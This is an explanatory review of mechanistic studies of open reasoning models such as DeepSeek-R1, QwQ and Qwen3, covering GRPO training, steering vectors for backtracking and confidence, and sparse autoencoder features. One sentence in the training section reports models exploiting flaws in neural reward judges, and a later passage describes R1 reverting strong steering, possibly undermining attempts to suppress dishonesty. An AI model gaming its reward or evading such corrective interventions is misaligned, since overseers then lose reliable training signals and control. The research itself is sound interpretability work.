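# Inside open reasoning models: mechanistic studies of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ, Qwen3 and their relatives

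## Open reasoning models and the tools used to look inside them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024 but did not release its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched o1 on competition mathematics and whose 671 billion weights anyone could download. Alibaba's Qwen team and others followed with open models of their own, and OpenAI later did the same with gpt-oss.

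When a model's weights are public, outsiders can record its internal state at every word, change that state while the model is writing, and compare the weights from before and after training. They can also stop a chain of thought after any sentence, edit it and let the model continue. Mechanistic research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, depends on this access.

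A reasoning model uses the same network to write its chain of thought and its response. It writes both one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes, the user's prompt comes first, then the chain of thought between two special markers, then the response. Anything in the chain of thought can therefore influence the response, though it is not guaranteed to.

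By 2022, people were getting ordinary models to write out chains of thought by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models do this without such a prompt, and at far greater length. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their model with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained to reason this way, on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8%. On the hardest problems, R1 wrote more than 18,000 tokens. In much of the extra text, the model checks a result, switches to another approach or starts again, often after the word "Wait".

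### Training on answers a program can check

Models learn this habit through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Guo and colleagues required answers to mathematics problems in a fixed format, so that a simple rule could compare them with the known solution. For programming problems, they ran the code against test cases. They also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but they didn't grade the reasoning itself. They did not use a second neural network as a judge because they had seen models exploit the flaws of such judges in long training runs, a problem known as reward hacking.

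DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which its researchers had introduced in an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath*. The older standard method, PPO, trains a separate network to predict how well an attempt will turn out and measures the result against that prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and compares several answers to the same problem with one another. Developers therefore tend to sample many more answers per problem than PPO users do, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to this reliance on comparison. Each answer gets an "advantage":

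advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses pass-or-fail scores. Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the first answer more probable and the other three less so. If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

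That last case explains why developers filter their problems by difficulty. The first case matters to anyone reading chains of thought because GRPO assigns one value to a whole answer, and every token in the answer receives it, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. A pointless "Wait" in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, so a phrase can become common during training without having helped the model reach correct answers.

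Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps. GRPO limits how much credit a single update gets for a change in probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty constrained this model only loosely, because the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

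Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Reflective words such as "mistake", "check" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning the model developed by itself, given only the right incentives.

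Part of the surge in "Wait" may come from a change in the length limit. According to the paper's appendix, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and length and accuracy both jumped at that point. The web pages in the pretraining data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and a good deal of reasoning text. As a check, the team ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1 existed. It reached 22.3% on the same examination, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so copied o1 reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy. The test doesn't show whether the base model, the pretrained network from which training starts, already had the habits of checking and backtracking.

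### How the studied models were made

Few of the models whose internals researchers have studied were trained as simply as R1-Zero. Most developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example texts. Some use only supervised fine-tuning and train the model on the output of a stronger reasoning model, a procedure known as distillation.

| Model | Starting point | Training for reasoning | Reinforcement learning of its own? |
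|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | GRPO from the start, no example texts | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Thousands of example texts, GRPO, about 800,000 further examples, a second round of GRPO | Yes |
| R1-Distill (six models, 1.5B to 70B) | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | Imitation of the same 800,000 examples | **No** |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Example texts, then reinforcement learning | Yes |
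| Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B | Their own Qwen3 base models | Example texts, GRPO, more example texts, a general round of reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B to 14B (including 8B) and 30B-A3B | Their own Qwen3 base models | Distillation from the two large Qwen3 models | **No** |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (0.5B to 32B) | Qwen2.5 base models | PPO from the start, no example texts | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's own pretrained model | Example texts and reinforcement learning, including practice in reasoning about safety policies | Yes |

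The "No" rows matter more than their number suggests, because many papers on "reasoning models" studied distilled ones. Of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues examined, three had no reinforcement learning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) studied nine models, four of them distilled. Distilled models are attractive partly because of their size, since an 8-billion-parameter model is far easier to run and record than R1. They can also perform better than models of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. When Guo and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's output scored 72.6%.

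A model trained to reproduce R1's text may not produce it the way R1 does, so studying that model cannot directly show what reinforcement learning does. Venhoff and colleagues measured a difference between the two kinds of training. Starting from the base model, they could recover far more of the reasoning model's gain when it had been trained purely with reinforcement learning.

R1's conversational manner is partly a design choice. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so human annotators rewrote samples of it in a natural first-person style, and DeepSeek's earlier V3 model generated more in the same style. DeepSeek trained R1 on these samples before starting its reinforcement learning, and the distilled models then learned from R1. Researchers who sort sentences by phrases such as "Okay, so I need to" are therefore detecting this chosen style as well as any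 underlying reasoning.

Models marked "Yes" in the last column can also have had very different amounts of reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage that used only 3,995 problems and raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps. That model had clearly acquired much of its skill before reinforcement learning started. The example texts it was trained on came from QwQ-32B. Qwen's model card for *QwQ-32B* lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the amount of either.

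Qwen3-8B is unusual among the distilled models. In the second phase of its training, it generated its own answers, and the training moved its probabilities for each token closer to those of a larger Qwen3 model. It was therefore trained on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but no program checked whether the answers were right.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest view of reinforcement learning by itself. The team started from Qwen2.5 base models, gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else, and published the code, data and weights. They used PPO, in which a second network predicts the outcome at each token. With their settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus that prediction, so credit can vary along the answer, which GRPO does not allow.

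A study of how reasoning training changes a model should compare the reasoning model with the model it was trained from. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes from a Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned. Some model families also share an origin despite their different names, since QwQ-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero and four of the six R1-Distill models all go back to Qwen2.5.

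### Residual streams, directions and the ways to test them

All these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For every token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream vector. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output back in. QwQ-32B has 64 layers, and the vector in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 entries. Researchers call the values at a given layer and token the activations.

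Nobody can interpret 1,536 numbers by reading them, so most studies look for directions. A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, and the studies assume that some property of the text (say, that the model is about to backtrack) grows stronger as the activations move along it. This assumption about how networks store information often works, but a property could also depend on a combination of features that no single direction captures.

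The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of one group of sentences from that of another. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. Three sentences that backtrack in chains of thought have activations (7, 1), (3, 9) and (5, 8), which average (5, 6). Three that do not backtrack have activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3), which average (2, 2). The candidate direction for backtracking is the difference, (3, 4).

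We measure how far an activation lies along the vector by scaling the vector to length one, which gives (0.6, 0.8), then multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. For (7, 1) that is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. The backtracking sentences score 5, 9 and 9.4, and the others score 2.2, 2.6 and 3.6.

The method captures every difference between the two groups, so if the backtracking sentences also come from harder problems or from later in the text, the vector will reflect that too. The choice of tokens also matters. Yamaguchi and colleagues built one version of their direction from the last tokens of the prompt and another from all the tokens of the chain of thought.

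**Steering** tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. The researcher adds the vector to the activations while the model generates text. In the toy case, adding (3, 4) to the non-backtracking activation (1, 2) gives (4, 6), and the reading rises from 2.2 to 7.2. If the model then backtracks more often, the direction has a causal effect. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb the text, so a convincing experiment also tries random vectors of the same size.

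**Ablation** removes part of a model's computation. The activation (7, 1) has a reading of 5, so the researcher subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (4, −3) with a reading of zero. Other experiments switch off whole components, such as an attention head, the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on what was removed, but the result is much less informative if the model also gets worse at everything else.

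A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. In the example, a rule that flags every reading above 4 sorts all six sentences correctly. A real probe learns how to weight the entries from labelled cases, and must be tested on new cases to check that it has not just memorised the old ones. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

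Unlike the methods so far, a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) does not require the researcher to name a property in advance. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. It is trained to copy the activation accurately while using few features. For example, with the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), it could write the activation (7, 1) as 5 times the first plus 5 times the second. To interpret a feature, the researcher looks for what the sentences that activate it most strongly have in common.

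SAEs usually have very large dictionaries. Venhoff and colleagues kept theirs to between 5 and 50 features and averaged the activations over whole sentences, to capture broad kinds of reasoning step instead of linguistic detail. They also note that SAEs of any size are trained to find directions that account for variation in the activations, which may not be the directions that cause the behaviour. They had to train separate steering vectors to test for causal effects.

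### What the evidence has to answer

Studies of outputs alone have not settled what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two contrasting results. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training makes existing solutions more frequent. Liu and colleagues found that their trained models reached solutions that the base models never produced.

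The effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend heavily on the starting model. Guo and colleagues got no meaningful gain on AIME from training an early 7-billion-parameter model this way, whereas Hu, Zhang and colleagues saw rewards and answer lengths climb steadily in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. In a model's output, a new ability can look identical to an old one used more often, but the two should differ inside the model. An old ability should have a direction in the base model that steering can bring out, while a new one should involve changes to features or weights.

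Researchers also study which of the thousands of tokens a model writes affect its answer. The reward in GRPO doesn't distinguish between these tokens, and how often something appears in the text doesn't show whether the model uses it. Researchers disagree about reflection, for example. According to Hu, Gu and colleagues, some think it keeps reasoning from collapsing, while Kang and colleagues found that it mostly confirms an answer the model has already reached. The direct test is to replace a sentence, have the model complete the rest many times, and check whether the final answers change.

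It is unclear whether these findings hold for closed models, whose internals only their developers can inspect. Results from R1-Distill-Llama-8B may not transfer for two reasons. The model was trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek's recipe for training R1 may differ from the closed developer's. Open-Reasoner-Zero avoids the first problem because it wasn't trained to imitate another model's reasoning. gpt-oss-20b reduces the second because OpenAI trained it with techniques related to those it used for its closed model o3.

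## Steering experiments on backtracking

Steering can test whether backtracking, in which a model drops one approach for another, has its own direction in the residual stream. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three R1-Distill models for backtracking and three other behaviors.

The researchers first read 100 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 alongside 100 answers from GPT-4o, and settled on six kinds of passage. The examples below come from a chain about a riddle whose answer is a map, which shows cities, forests and rivers but contains no houses, trees or water.

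| Label | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initializing | Restates the task | "Okay, so I came across this riddle." |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from its current approach | The answer must contain cities but lack houses |
| Adding knowledge | Recalls a fact | "Forests are made of trees" |
| Example testing | Tries out a case | Maybe it's a city without residential buildings |
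| Uncertainty estimation | States its doubt | "That might be a stretch, though." |
| Backtracking | Drops its approach for another | "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" |

GPT-4o then labelled all the chains, splitting any sentence that did two things at once. The categories are not always distinct. In the example-testing sentence, the model goes on to reject its own suggestion, which another reader might have labelled backtracking. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's labels included both false positives and false negatives.

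On 100 tasks, five R1-Distill models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per task, compared with 14.4 for five comparable models without reasoning training. The reasoning models devoted a larger share of their text to backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and a smaller share to recalling facts. Initializing and deduction took up similar shares in both groups, so the team didn't try to steer them.

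To build the vectors, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from formal logic to lateral thinking, and let each model reason for up to 1,000 tokens. For every labelled passage, they averaged the residual stream over up to ten tokens. They included the token just before the passage, since the model may already be shifting to the new behaviour there. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset and scaled the result to the length of a typical activation.

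That gave one candidate vector per layer. The team compared them by attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much adding a vector would change the next-token prediction, without running every intervention. The estimated effects were largest in the middle layers. For backtracking, the team chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 17 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They avoided early layers where the vectors closely resembled the input vectors of particular tokens, because those vectors probably captured vocabulary more than behaviour.

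On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing produced more of that behaviour, and subtracting it produced less. The paper plots these changes as shares of tokens but doesn't give the numbers, and it doesn't report whether steering changed how many answers were correct. GPT-4o labelled both the text used to build the vectors and the steered text, so any consistent labelling mistake would have shaped the vectors and then been counted as a success.

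The backtracking and uncertainty vectors pointed in moderately similar directions, while most other pairs showed little similarity. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that models often express doubt before they change approach. The overlap leaves it unclear exactly what the "backtracking" vector represents.

### A direction taken from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether the base model already has such a direction before anyone trains it to reason. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the model it came from, in four steps:

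1. The distilled model wrote chains of thought for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked.
2. The researchers fed the same text to the base model and recorded its residual stream at layer 10.
3. They averaged the activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.
4. They added the resulting vector to each model's activations while it generated new text.

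The third step differs from the earlier method in that its window usually falls at the start of the sentence preceding the backtracking, before the word "Wait" has appeared. Vectors from this window steered the distilled model better than vectors from the backtracking sentence. The researchers also built a second vector in the same way from the distilled model's activations, and tried both vectors on both models.

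| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated vectors in a space this large score close to 0. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that comes before backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the distilled model to act on it.

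The left-hand column is weaker evidence than the right-hand one. The base model may be able to backtrack even though this one vector didn't make it do so, and Venhoff's group later trained vectors that produced much of a reasoning model's behaviour in base models. The researchers also recorded the base model's activations while it was processing text written by a reasoning model. The experiment shows that these activations contain some information about such text, but that information may play no part when the base model generates its own text.

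### Counting "wait" and "hmm"

To measure backtracking in the steered text, the team used a simple count:

backtracking score = (number of times "wait" or "hmm" appears) ÷ (number of words in the chain)

A 500-word chain with four uses of "wait" and one of "hmm" scores 1%. The score is easy to compute, but a model can write "wait" without revising anything, or revise without writing it. The team compared a version that counts only "wait" with GPT-4o's labels. In unsteered text, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, and 65% of the sentences it labelled as backtracking contained the word. The researchers read the sentences containing "wait" themselves and judged about 83% to be backtracking. The disagreement arose partly because GPT-4o had put backtracking sentences under other labels, such as uncertainty.

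Under strong steering, GPT-4o labelled only 48% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, though these still made up 63% of all the sentences it labelled that way. Counting sentences with "wait" therefore slightly exaggerates the effect of steering. At those percentages, a tenfold rise in such sentences would correspond to a nearly eightfold rise in sentences that GPT-4o labels as backtracking.

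In *ReflCtrl*, a separate team (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar error rate in the same distilled model. They flagged steps containing "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively", and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. The judge labelled 65% of the flagged steps as reflective, and the expressions caught 59% of all the steps it labelled that way. When the team rebuilt their steering direction from the judge's labels, it had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the original and shortened the reasoning by a similar amount. Rough labels seem good enough for finding a direction, even if they are poor for counting how often a model backtracks.

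Ward and colleagues also tested whether any change to the activations would have the same effect. They tried adding the average activation, adding random noise, amplifying each activation along its own direction, and adding vectors built from deduction or initializing passages. Their backtracking vector increased backtracking far more than any of these. They plot the differences but don't give the numbers.

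Noise alone made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, and the text stayed coherent. Perhaps the later layers respond to a disturbed computation as they would to a mistake that needs checking, but the team left this for future work.

### Doubt, revision or the word "Wait"

A vector that makes a model backtrack could represent a decision to revise, or uncertainty that then leads the model to revise. It could also just make the word "Wait" more likely, which leads to a revision because text after "Wait" usually contains one.

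Ward's team tested the last possibility with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it would favour if no more layers followed. The base model's layer-10 vector did not favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, though they steered less well. This rules out the layer-10 vector directly raising the probability of those words. However, the more than 20 layers after it could still turn it into a tendency to write "Wait" without changing the reasoning more broadly.

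The same team's probing results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents a decision to backtrack. Such a signal should appear shortly before the model backtracks and be absent otherwise. But the direction was active across much of the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that combine to trigger backtracking. Consistent with this, steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They also looked for a link to uncertainty, but in their post they call the results inconclusive and say they don't know what concept the direction represents.

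The word "wait" has more than one use. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at successive points in its reasoning and measured the probability of the correct answer. In chains that ended correctly, this probability often jumped. Before the jump, "wait" tended to introduce a new line of thought, and after it, a recheck of an answer the model had already reached. A steering direction built from sentences containing "wait" mixes these two uses. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), which used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, also found separate features before "wait" for restarting, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

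Models can also revise their reasoning without writing "wait." *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that blocked the word whenever the model gave it a low probability. The reasoning chains became shorter, performance held up, and the model could still reconsider in other words when it needed to.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty directly in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied Qwen3-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Olmo 3 32B Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the points where each model states an answer and could stop. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning chains, the model proposed only one answer, but stated it about five to nine times on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least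 half of the earlier proposals and at most about 2% of the final ones.

The team built a confidence direction and a commitment direction. For the confidence direction, they inserted a sentence after each proposal asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. They did not use whether the model later backtracked. For the commitment direction, they subtracted the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. They then tried both adding and subtracting each direction at a single token, and the table gives the gap between the two outcomes.

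| Model | Probability of a backtracking word: confidence direction | Probability of a backtracking word: commitment direction | Stated confidence (0–9): confidence direction | Stated confidence (0–9): commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Making the model more or less confident changed how likely it was to backtrack, but pushing it towards or away from backtracking had little effect on its stated confidence. We would expect this pattern if doubt leads to backtracking. The two steering directions, confidence and commitment, were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Through the logit lens, Olmo's confidence direction corresponded to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while its commitment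 direction corresponded to "But", "However" and the marker that closes the chain of thought. A vector built only from examples of backtracking may therefore act mostly on the words at the turning point.

The same study found that when steering made a backtracking word less likely, the model often kept reasoning without one. In Qwen3-32B, at proposals where the model had been about to backtrack, steering towards confidence at one token lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 70 percentage points, but raised the share of chains that ended within the next 128 tokens by only 16 points. When the team instead inserted an extra sentence stating the answer confidently, the probability of a backtracking word fell by only 14 points, but the share of chains that ended soon rose by 27 points.

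These experiments show that confidence can control backtracking, but not how much it normally does. Without steering, activations further along the confidence direction correlated with stopping in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen3-32B (0.64), but not in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (0.00). The first two models had reinforcement learning, while the third learned by imitation and may have copied R1's habit of checking without connecting the decision to stop to its own confidence. Three models are too few to establish this, and even in the distilled model the direction tracked the probability of a backtracking word. Models also stop for other reasons. In some chains, the model remarks on how long it has spent and settles for an answer in which it expresses little confidence.

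Yan and colleagues found a weaker sign of uncertainty in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy averaged 0.73 in steps just before reflection and 0.60 in other steps, but the two groups overlapped a lot.

Of the three readings, uncertainty has the best support as a cause of backtracking in these models. This doesn't establish what Ward's team's vector represents, because Cheng's team worked with larger models and built their direction from confidence ratings. Comparing the two directions in one model would help clarify this.

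### Whether less backtracking costs accuracy

Chains with more reflection tend to end in wrong answers more often. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Hwang and colleagues found that "Wait" had an average probability of 26% at the start of a paragraph in chains that reached a wrong answer and 15% in chains that reached a correct one. Hard problems could explain this, since they cause both more reflection and more errors. When Yan and colleagues grouped grade-school mathematics problems by difficulty, the reflection rate was 37.5% for hard problems and 25.8% for easy ones, and within each group reflection no longer correlated with accuracy.

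Steering avoids this problem because it changes the amount of reflection on the same questions. Yan's team added their vector only at the first token of each new paragraph, where the model selects its next reasoning step. Adding it at every token damaged the text at high strengths because the disturbances built up.

In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method on two Qwen3 models and QwQ-32B. They took the difference between reflective and other activations, then removed its component along the average of all reasoning activations. At a few selected layers, they removed 30% of the model's activation along the resulting direction. The table shows both teams' results from suppressing reflection on MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

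| Study | Model | Test | Change in reasoning tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | −31.6% | −3.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | −32.2% | −2.2 |
| Yan and colleagues | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | −20.9% | −0.3 |
| Hu, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | −6.6% | −0.4 |
| Hu, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | −21.8% | −0.1 |
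| Hu, Wen and colleagues | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | −26.4% | −0.8 |
| Hu, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | −9.6% | −1.5 |
| Hu, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | −21.0% | −1.5 |
| Hu, Wen and colleagues | QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | −15.8% | −2.1 |

The larger models lost little on mathematics, which means much of their checking there was unnecessary. Yan's team saw the same trend in three sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen on grade-school problems. Strong suppression lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 1.6 points, the 7-billion model's by 0.9 and the 14-billion model's by 0.1.

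QwQ-32B matters here because it was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and Venhoff and colleagues had left open whether their findings would extend to such models. Both later teams could shorten its reasoning with a reflection direction. But their accuracy figures are hard to compare. Before steering, QwQ-32B scored 93.1% on MATH-500 in one study and 75.6% in the other, with chains of similar length. The teams may have extracted or graded the answers differently, and a gap that large makes a change of less than a point on this model hard to interpret.

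Yan's method had little effect on Qwen3-8B when Hu, Wen and colleagues applied it, lengthening the model's reasoning chains on MATH-500 by 2.4%. Models seem to vary a good deal in how easily their reflection can be steered, even when they come from the same developer.

The loss in accuracy also depends on what else the steering direction contains. When Hu, Wen and colleagues skipped the step that removes the part shared with general reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 43% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond instead of 21% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. That difference is only seven questions, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that a plain difference of means captures useful reasoning along with reflection. This may also explain some of the accuracy losses in Yan's results.

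Banning words is a cruder alternative to steering. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that stops the model from writing any of 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "maybe". Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches on two distilled models and found that steering lost less accuracy than the ban while cutting token use by a similar amount.

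Inducing reflection brought almost no benefit. When Yan's team steered towards it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used 50% more tokens on MATH-500 and gained 0.9 points, and QwQ-32B used 33% more and showed no measurable gain. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that suppressing reflection tends to change accuracy more than enhancing reflection does.

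In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, suppression reduced accuracy most on medium MATH-500 problems, from 60.0% to 53.2%. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.8% on easy problems and stayed at about 12% on hard ones, where the model solved so few that accuracy had little room to fall. Checking seems to have mattered most in the medium group, but that group contained only 41 problems.

Timing may also matter. Cheng and colleagues began steering towards confidence after an early answer proposal and continued from there. Across their three models, this removed an average of 1,323 tokens and about four further proposals. Accuracy fell little, though they had chosen the steering strengths partly to keep it steady. Steering away from confidence added 2,511 tokens.

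When the researchers steered gently from the first token, chains became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's score on the 2026 AIME dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%. The researchers think that early confidence makes the model skip checks on steps that later reasoning depends on. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought Olmo back up to 79.2%, but it didn't help R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which scored 63.3% unsteered, 60.8% when steered from the start and 58.3% with the delay. AIME has only 30 problems, too few to show whether the two models respond differently to the delay.

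## Sparse autoencoder studies of reasoning features

Venhoff and colleagues built their steering vectors from labelled sentences, so they could only study behaviours that someone had already named. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove that limit, but their dictionaries can hold tens of thousands of features, and researchers still have to decide which concern reasoning. Much of the disagreement over these studies is about how researchers make that decision.

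### Goodfire's features in the full DeepSeek-R1

Most SAE work on reasoning uses small distilled models. An exception is *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), for which Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained two SAEs on R1 itself. One used R1's activations on Goodfire's own reasoning dataset, and the other used its activations on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. Few outsiders can run a model this big, so Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

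Some features correspond to habits of reasoning, such as backtracking. Others concern the content of a problem (such as division) or how long the model thinks, like one Goodfire labelled "Answer Quickly". These examples are hand-picked, and Goodfire doesn't say what share of the dictionary it could interpret.

Steering R1 with these features produced two effects the team had not seen in ordinary models. Researchers usually steer from the first token of a response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". The team also found attention sinks, tokens with far stronger activations than normal, near the end of that opening. In other models, these sit at the start of the response.

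The second effect appeared when the team steered too hard. An ordinary model fixates on the amplified concept and then becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent at still higher strengths. For example, when the team asked R1 for the meaning of life, amplifying "Answer Quickly" shortened its thinking only within a limited range of strengths.

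More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suspects that such openings appeared so often in training that R1 treats them as part of the prompt. The position of the attention sinks fits this hypothesis. A further test would be to make R1 begin with a different sentence and steer it from the first token.

The team suspects that the second effect occurs because R1 detects when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects for this, perhaps because its training rewarded it for detecting when its reasoning had gone wrong. Ward and colleagues saw something similar in a distilled model, which wrote "Wait" more often when they added random noise. But Goodfire had not systematically studied how often either effect occurs, and a handful of examples can't show that reasoning training is the cause. If the reversion is common, increasing the strength may be a poor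 way to suppress a behaviour such as dishonesty.

### ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, automated the search for reasoning features in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19 on a billion tokens, half from ordinary text and half from R1's reasoning. On average, 85 features were active per token.

The team began with words. They compared R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems, looked for words that R1 used much more often, and dropped those that are common in books anyway. From the rest they chose ten that signal uncertainty, exploration or reflection. ReasonScore then measures how far a feature's activity concentrates around these words:

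ReasonScore = (share near the words × evenness^0.7) − share elsewhere

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' average activations. "Near" means from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it. Evenness (a normalised entropy) is 1 if the feature is equally active around all the words and 0 if it is active around only one.

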